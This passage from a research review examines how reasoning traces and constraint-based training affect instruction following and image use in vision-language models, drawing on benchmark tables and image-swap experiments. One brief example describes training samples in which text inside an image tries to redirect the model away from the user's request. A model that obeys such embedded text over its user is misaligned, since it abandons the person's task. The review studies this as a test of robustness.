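A model may still be able to follow instructions after training has changed its weights. *VerIF* (2025) gave two text-only models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt. One was trained on ordinary examples and the other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on reasoning traces. For both, the share of prompts with at least one fully compliant answer was more than 20% higher than with a single attempt. Some of those successes are luck, since 64 attempts give a model many chances to meet a requirement such as avoiding commas by accident. But reinforcement learning makes a model's better answers more frequent, so it needs only an occasional success.

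Xiao and colleagues used this approach on vision-language models. Alongside their benchmark, MM-IFEval-Pro, they built 13,547 training samples in Chinese and English, with an average of three constraints each. They kept an ordinary sample only if a vision-language model could produce an answer that met all its constraints, which removed contradictory requests. Programs did all the checking, and the reward during training was the share of constraints met, so an answer that met two of three earned 0.67.

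Some samples also tested whether text in an image could distract the model. For example, the image might contain the words "Classify the following review" while the user asked the model to transcribe the text. A model that classified the review instead of transcribing the text got no credit.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, before and after | InternVL3.5-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MM-IFEval-Pro | 78.73 → 89.31 | 64.64 → 87.55 |
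| MM-IFEval, compose-level | 61.28 → 65.02 | 51.57 → 55.92 |
| MM-IFEval, perception-level | 51 → 52 | 34 → 33 |
| MIA-Bench | 84.86 → 86.46 | 82.11 → 84.55 |
| IFEval (text-only) | 83.92 → 86.69 | 72.64 → 78.93 |

The gains of 10.58 and 22.91 points on MM-IFEval-Pro are large, but its test prompts come from the same process as the training samples and use the same kinds of constraint. Gains on the other benchmarks are between 1.6 and 6.3 points, except on the perception-level questions, where each model's score changed by one question out of 100. The training taught the models to control their output and hardly affected how well they read the image. Average scores on nine general benchmarks, which cover tasks such as visual mathematics and document reading, changed by less than half a point.

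This is strong evidence that training can improve adherence in a vision-language model. It doesn't show that training can restore adherence that a thinking variant has lost, because the Qwen experiment trained only the Instruct variant. InternVL3.5-8B can reason before answering, but Xiao and colleagues don't compare its results with and without reasoning.

Training on this fairly small dataset raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's MIA-Bench score by 1.6 points, while the 8B Thinking variant led the Instruct variant by only 0.4 points in the Qwen team's own tests. A modest difference in how much each variant was trained to follow constraints could therefore produce a gap of that size, or hide one.

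Text-only work suggests that a model can learn to follow constraints while writing reasoning traces. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded models for meeting constraints that a program could check. A Qwen2.5-7B base model, trained with a template that made it reason before answering, reached 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench. The instruct-style Tülu 3 8B rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The two runs differ in starting model, template and permitted length, so comparing them can't show whether the traces helped.

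Training on constraints alone also lowered Tülu's preference score on AlpacaEval from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, a model trained this way tends to follow the rule but write a worse recipe.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test would train two copies of one vision-language model on the same image prompts, with the same reward for meeting constraints and giving correct answers. Only one copy would write a reasoning trace before each answer. The reward would depend only on the final answer. Software would insert the markers around the trace, so neither copy would need a separate format reward.

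The experimenter would then test each copy with and without a trace. Let *S*(*a*, *b*) be the adherence score of the copy trained in mode *a* and tested in mode *b*, where T means with a trace and N means without. The gap between the two copies, each in its own mode, splits into two parts:

*S*(T, T) − *S*(N, N) = [*S*(T, T) − *S*(T, N)] + [*S*(T, N) − *S*(N, N)]

The first bracket is the effect of writing a trace when answering, and the second is the lasting effect of training with traces. Suppose the scores were 80 for *S*(T, T), 83 for *S*(T, N) and 79 for *S*(N, N). The thinking copy would lead by one point, because training with traces would raise its score by four points and writing a trace would lower it by three. Published comparisons of separate variants report only the net difference, which in this example is one point.

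The closest existing multimodal experiment measures whether answers are correct. In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-Instruct models with and without reasoning traces, using the same data and training settings. The table gives the models' accuracy on visual puzzles, visual mathematics and CV-Bench, which tests spatial perception.

| Test | 2B, with trace | 2B, without | 7B, with trace | 7B, without |
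|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 70.36 | 76.76 | 80.36 | 80.67 |
| PuzzleVQA | 52.50 | 70.85 | 66.60 | 80.65 |
| MathVista | 44.90 | 48.80 | 64.60 | 59.10 |

Giving the models trained with traces an empty thinking block at test time improved their accuracy on CV-Bench and the puzzles, but they still scored well below the models trained without traces. Writing the trace and training with traces both lowered accuracy on those tasks, so both brackets in the notation above were negative.

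Another version of the training placed the reasoning after the answer, where it couldn't influence the answer. On CV-Bench, this 2B model scored 73.65, about three points above the model that reasoned first and three below the one that didn't reason. The gap between this model and the one that didn't reason must come from the training or the prompt.

The two main conditions differed in their rewards as well as in whether the models produced a reasoning trace. The models that reasoned had an extra reward for using the right markers, while the others earned a reward only if their whole output matched the correct answer exactly, which is itself a strict format requirement. The results also depend on the task. *Think or Not?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to operate an Android phone and found that including the reasoning raised accuracy but made outputs longer.

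Studies of text-only models have come closer to the full design. The Thought Preference Optimization study and Bhaskar and colleagues each trained matching models with and without traces, but rewarded answers that a judge or reward model preferred. PatternRL penalised untidy answers in vision-language models, but only in models without a separate trace. An experiment on adherence would combine matched pairs with rewards like those of Xiao and colleagues. It would need to test constraints that the models hadn't practised, since most of the gain on MM-IFEval-Pro didn't carry over to other benchmarks. It would also need a third copy of the model, trained equally with and without traces, so that neither mode was unfamiliar when tested.

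The experimenter would still have to decide whether equal training means the same number of steps or the same computing time, because a model that writes traces produces far more text for each answer. In the experiment by Li, Zhong and colleagues, training the 2B model for CV-Bench took 599 minutes with traces and 139 without. At that ratio, the thinking copy would use over four times as much computing time if the steps were equal, and would train on far fewer prompts if the computing time were equal. If the result depended on which one was held equal, part of the apparent effect of reasoning would come from the training budget.

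## How images and model size change the effect

Training a language model to answer questions about images can make it follow instructions less reliably, even before it is trained to reason. A long reasoning trace can also make the model attend less to the image. Text-only studies can't detect either problem, so their results may not apply to prompts with images.

### The cost of learning to see

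*Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, from December 2025, measured how much instruction-following ability language models lose after visual fine-tuning. The researchers connected the same image encoder to two language models, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and fine-tuned the combined models on different sets of examples. They then tested how well each model followed instructions about labels in text-only tasks. One task was to read a film review and output only "positive" or "negative". In other versions, the labels were "foo" and "bar", or the model had to label a positive review "negative", so it couldn't succeed by giving the usual answer. The score fell if the model added words to the label.

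Fine-tuning on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a widely used collection of image conversations, clearly lowered the scores. A typical failure was "The sentiment of the movie review is positive", which is the correct judgement but not in the requested format. The collection contains no explicit instructions about output format, so fine-tuning on it did little to maintain the models' ability to follow such instructions.

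The images don't seem to be the main cause. The researchers also trained the language models on captions instead of images, and the models again did better when the examples stated an output format. The only Llama 2 model that didn't get worse was trained on captions with stated formats.

Adding 5,000 image examples with stated formats, about 3% of the combined training set, raised both models' scores, recovering some of the loss. The added instructions came from IFEval and were unrelated to labelling reviews, so the gain did not come from practising the test task. The improvement is more impressive because, in a sample of 100 added examples, only 83% of the answers followed their own format instruction.

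Newer models may avoid this loss. The Qwen team ran the text-only IFEval on both Qwen3-VL and the earlier Qwen3 models, which don't take images. From 4B to 32B, the Qwen3-VL Instruct variants scored 0.7 to 2.1 points higher than Qwen3 with thinking off. Among the Thinking variants, the 32B model scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen3 with thinking on, but the 8B model scored 1.8 points lower and the 30B-A3B model 4.8 points lower. The two generations differ in much more than vision, so these figures don't isolate its effect. They do show that moving to a vision-language model can change the gap between Instruct and Thinking scores.

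### How a trace can crowd out the image

A long reasoning trace competes with the image for the model's attention, just as it competes with a constraint in the instructions. This does no harm if the model has already extracted the information it needs from the image.

A model can also use the trace in place of the image. Once it has written "the pears cost four euros", it can use that sentence instead of the price board in the image. If the price is wrong, or the trace omits a detail the answer needs, the model has to go back to the image.

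*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* reports that reasoning greatly improved logical inference and results on hard problems, but could make models fail at basic visual questions. It uses the term "visual forgetting" for models' growing tendency to disregard the image as they reason for longer.

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models really look at an image again by swapping it partway through their reasoning. They built 800 pairs of nearly identical images with different answers, such as a diagram with a 60° angle in one version and 50° in the other. After a model had reasoned about one image, the software replaced that image with the other, kept the model's reasoning, and added a sentence beginning "Wait, let me check the figure again". The model then continued with full access to the new image. Five volunteers who compared samples of the pairs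 found the relevant difference every time.

The table gives accuracy in the ordinary test and after the swap.

| Model | Instruct, ordinary → swapped | Thinking, ordinary → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% → 46.6% | 76.0% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5% → 49.6% | 81.1% → 26.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% → 61.8% | 84.9% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 81.1% → 61.3% | 88.8% → 34.1% |

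At every model size, the Thinking variants had higher ordinary scores than the non-Thinking variants but lower scores after the image was swapped. The ordinary scores appear to be for the first image of each pair. The 235B Thinking variant lost 55 points, but it scored 84.4% on the replacement image alone, so about 50 of those points were lost because of the swap itself.

The model's accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of its earlier reasoning, averaging 67.5% with a quarter of the trace, 40.8% with three quarters, and 34.1% with all of it. But when the researchers ended the model's turn and added a user message, "Check the image again and re-examine", accuracy returned to 85.4%. The old trace was still there, so its length alone can't explain the failure. The 8B Thinking variant recovered less completely, from 36.6% to 67.5%.

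Shi and colleagues also doubled the 8B models' attention to the image after the swap. The Thinking variant rose from 36.6% to 54.8% and the Instruct variant from 46.6% to 54.5%, which left them almost level. Because they changed the attention directly, the result is good evidence that too little attention to the image causes part of the failure.

Images don't normally change while a model is reasoning, and if the image hasn't changed, it is reasonable for the model to rely on what it has already written about it. The experiment shows that models often don't re-examine the image after writing "let me check the figure again", but it doesn't measure how often this causes errors in normal use.

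### Mistakes the model made by itself

A follow-up study, *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, August 2026), comes closer to normal use. It used the same image pairs but kept only those where the model could answer correctly for both images. One test gave the model its earlier reasoning about the old image, then repeated the question in a new user turn with the new image. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the answer for the new image 22.6% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the Instruct variant. At 32B, the figures were 31.8% for Thinking and 60.0% for Instruct.

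The 8B Thinking variant repeated its old answer only 7.0% of the time, while about 70% of its responses matched neither image, so repetition explains few of its errors. Many of the responses that matched neither image may have been unfinished. Another experiment in the study limited responses to 256 tokens, and a thinking model can easily use that many before it reaches an answer. If a similar limit applied here, it would also explain why the same model scored 67.5% in the very similar conversation that Shi and colleagues tested. These gaps are therefore weak evidence that reasoning training makes a model ignore the image.

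When 16 models in Fan and colleagues' study continued from an intact trace about the old image, they gave the new image's answer in an average of 14.3% of cases. Removing sentences that contained evidence, such as numbers, observations and deductions, raised the figure to 59.5%, while removing a similar amount of other text raised it only to 15.8%. So it was mostly old statements about what the picture showed that misled the models, and a trace full of general remarks would probably mislead them much less.

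The researchers also collected mistakes that models had made on ordinary questions, without swapping any images. They asked each model to look again, with its mistaken reasoning either kept in the conversation or removed.

| Model | Corrected, reasoning kept | Corrected, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34.7% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 42.3% | 61.4% |
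| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 25.6% | 52.0% |

Some of the corrections in the last column are luck, since a second independent attempt will sometimes succeed. But all four models corrected fewer mistakes when they could see their own earlier reasoning, and the difference was larger for the Thinking variants, at about 25 points compared with 18 or 19 for the others. This is the best evidence that the problem occurs outside the artificial swap.

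### Long, wrong traces

Thinking can improve a model's overall accuracy on visual tasks even if it leads the model to neglect the image. In *When to Think and When to Look*, Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025) tested InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL models on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images from 30 subjects. Each model answered every question ten times, with a generous length limit. Thinking raised overall accuracy at every size, from 4B to 32B.

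Thinking helped most in subjects that need calculation, such as physics and engineering. In literature, history, art and music, where recognising the picture matters more, the 8B and 32B instruct models often did as well as the thinking models or better. Traces for wrong answers also tended to be at least as long as those for correct answers. On one question, the 32B thinking model failed all ten times, while its instruct counterpart answered correctly with a single token.

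Bi and colleagues measured how much better the models predicted each word of the trace with the real image than with an image of random noise, to see when they used the picture. The real image helped repeatedly in successful traces, often in short bursts, and helped less in failed ones. They then inserted phrases such as "Looking back at the image" whenever a Qwen3-VL trace showed signs of doubt. Accuracy on MMMU rose by more than two points at all three model sizes, and the traces became shorter by about a third or more.

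This seems to conflict with the swap experiment, where a similar sentence helped little. Timing may explain the difference, since Shi and colleagues usually added their sentence after the model had worked out a complete answer, whereas these phrases interrupted a trace that was still uncertain. The shorter traces may also have helped by themselves. The researchers found their phrases using the same MMMU questions they tested on, although accuracy also rose on five other benchmarks.

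### What this means for visual constraints

These experiments all measure whether a model uses the image to get the right answer. None of them tests whether it follows explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a banned word, so any conclusion about instruction following is an inference.

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a desk and the instruction "List only the objects to the left of the lamp, in lowercase, in at most ten words." It can check the lowercase and word limit by reading its own draft, but it must check the objects' positions against the photograph. If its reasoning trace puts the mug on the wrong side of the lamp, rereading the trace will confirm the mistake.

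This weakens the argument that a model can use its trace to check a draft, because the check works only if the model uses the right evidence. A comma ban can be checked against the draft itself, but checking a visual constraint requires the picture, which the model may barely attend to by then. Self-checking therefore may not help equally with both.

Reasoning can still improve the model's first reading of the image. A constraint such as "name the cheapest item on each shelf" requires several comparisons, which the model can record in its reasoning trace. In the OmniCap-IF test of video captions, for instance, the Thinking variant of Qwen3-Omni met more of the visual content constraints than the Instruct variant. Thinking is more likely to hurt when a constraint depends on one small detail that the model misreads early and then builds on. Most models scored lowest on visual constraints in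 VSysBench, and this explanation could be tested there if compliance with those constraints were reported with thinking on and off.

### Tasks that require an exact output

Some visual tasks allow little variation in the form of the answer. OCRBench, scored out of 1,000, tests how well models read text in images. ODinW-13 tests object detection, where a model names each object and gives the coordinates of a box around it. Its score, out of 100, measures how well the boxes and names match the correct ones. The table compares the Qwen team's results on these two benchmarks with the same models' results on the text-only IFEval.

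| Model | OCRBench, Instruct → Thinking | ODinW-13, Instruct → Thinking | IFEval, Instruct → Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 858 → 792 | 43.4 → 36.0 | 68.2 → 75.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 881 → 808 | 48.2 → 39.4 | 82.3 → 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 896 → 819 | 44.7 → 39.8 | 83.7 → 83.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 903 → 839 | 47.5 → 42.3 | 85.8 → 81.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 895 → 855 | 46.6 → 41.8 | 84.7 → 87.8 |
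| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 920 → 875 | 48.6 → 43.2 | 87.8 → 88.2 |

The Thinking variants did worse on both visual tests at all six sizes. Each test combines different kinds of error into one number, so the scores can't show whether the models failed to produce the required output. If a sign says "LITE BITES" and the model writes "LIGHT BITES", it may have misread the sign, or read it correctly and then fixed the spelling while reasoning. In detection, a model loses points if it overlooks a bicycle, draws the box in the wrong place, calls the bicycle a "bike" or writes the coordinates in a form the software can't read.

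Other results make a general formatting problem less likely. On RefCOCO, where the task is to draw a box around one described object, the two variants scored within a point of each other at every size. The Thinking variants can therefore write a valid box, though a long list of boxes gives them more chances to make a mistake. On DocVQA, which tests question answering about documents, the gap was never more than 1.1 points, so they can also read ordinary printed text. On OmniDocBench, which tests converting whole pages into structured text, the Thinking variants made fewer errors on English pages at three of the six sizes and more at the other three.

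The IFEval scores also suggest that reasoning didn't make these models generally worse at following format instructions. The Thinking variant scored higher in four of the six pairs, including the 2B pair, where it had one of the larger losses on both visual tests. The losses on OCRBench and ODinW-13 more likely come from how the Thinking variants read images, or from training that emphasized science and mathematics. Since the variants have different weights, the scores can't separate these two causes either.

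The IFEval comparison is also flawed because the Qwen team used different sampling settings for the two variants. The presence penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written, was 2.0 for the three smallest Instruct models and 1.5 for their Thinking counterparts. The higher penalty could make it harder for the Instruct models to repeat a keyword three times, for example, and so exaggerate the benefit of thinking in small models.

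### Does the effect depend on size?

Results from small open models would help predict how reasoning affects larger ones if it became steadily more helpful or harmful as models grew. The table shows the change in score with thinking, from the smallest model in each series to the largest. The Qwen3 and Hunyuan rows compare the same model with thinking turned on and off, while the Qwen3-VL rows compare separate thinking and non-thinking variants.

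| Series | Test | Input | Change in points, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 32B | IFEval, greedy decoding | Text only | −3.5, −2.4, −1.3, −0.6, −2.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 32B | IFEval, recommended sampling | Text only | +4.3, +0.7, +2.0, +0.6, +1.8 |
| Hunyuan, 1.8B to A13B | IFEval, greedy decoding | Text only | +1.7, +3.3, 0.0, +1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B to 235B | IFEval | Text only | +6.9, +0.3, −0.5, −4.1, +3.1, +0.4 |
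| Qwen3-VL, 2B to 235B | Multi-IF | Text only | +15.7, +12.1, +8.3, +6.9, +6.0, +2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B to 235B | MIA-Bench | Image and text | +2.0, +1.3, +0.4, +0.4, +0.5, +1.4 |

On IFEval, the effect of reasoning doesn't change steadily with model size. With greedy decoding, Qwen3's loss shrinks up to 14B and then grows again at 32B. Hunyuan's gains go up and down, and Qwen3-VL's largest gain and largest loss are both in or near the smaller half of its size range. Differences of a point or two between neighbouring sizes could easily be due to chance.

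The multi-turn test, Multi-IF, is the exception. Thinking helped at every size, but the gain shrank from 15.7 points at 2B to 2.8 at 235B. Different weights can't fully explain this, because the text-only Qwen3 models, which turn thinking on and off without changing weights, show nearly the same pattern, with gains falling from 8.0 points at 1.7B to 2.3 at 32B. Small models' greater room to improve is also only part of the explanation, because thinking removed 28% of the 2B model's shortfall from a perfect score and only 12% of the 235B model's. Perhaps small models are worse at keeping track of instructions from earlier turns, and listing them in a reasoning trace helps.

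"Size" is also ambiguous for some of these models. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The Multi-IF gains no longer fall with every increase in size when models are ordered by the parameters they use per token, though they still do among the four models that use all their parameters.

Shi and colleagues found that the swap lowered the 235B Thinking variant's score more than the 8B one's, whereas Fan and colleagues found that larger models used the new image more often in all five series they compared. Much of this apparent disagreement about size comes from measuring the drop in score. The larger Thinking variant lost more points mainly because it had started higher, and after the swap the two scored about the same, 36.6% for the 8B model and 34.1% for the 235B model. Among the Instruct variants, by contrast, the score after the swap rose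 from 46.6% at 8B to 61.3% at 235B. Greater size therefore helped the Instruct variant detect the new image but did little for the Thinking variant.

Bi and colleagues found that larger models wrote shorter reasoning traces than smaller ones for questions of similar difficulty, and that thinking improved their accuracy less. If long traces cause models to lose track of constraints, larger models should be less affected, but the IFEval results show no such pattern.

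Qwen3-VL on MIA-Bench is the only series with more than two model sizes that tests explicit constraints on image prompts. The gains from thinking are largest at 2B, nearly zero at the middle sizes and larger again at 235B, but four of the six are similar to or smaller than the variation between runs. On current evidence, thinking may help the smallest models most, especially in multi-turn text conversations, but a vision-language model's size is a poor guide to whether thinking will make it follow instructions better or worse.
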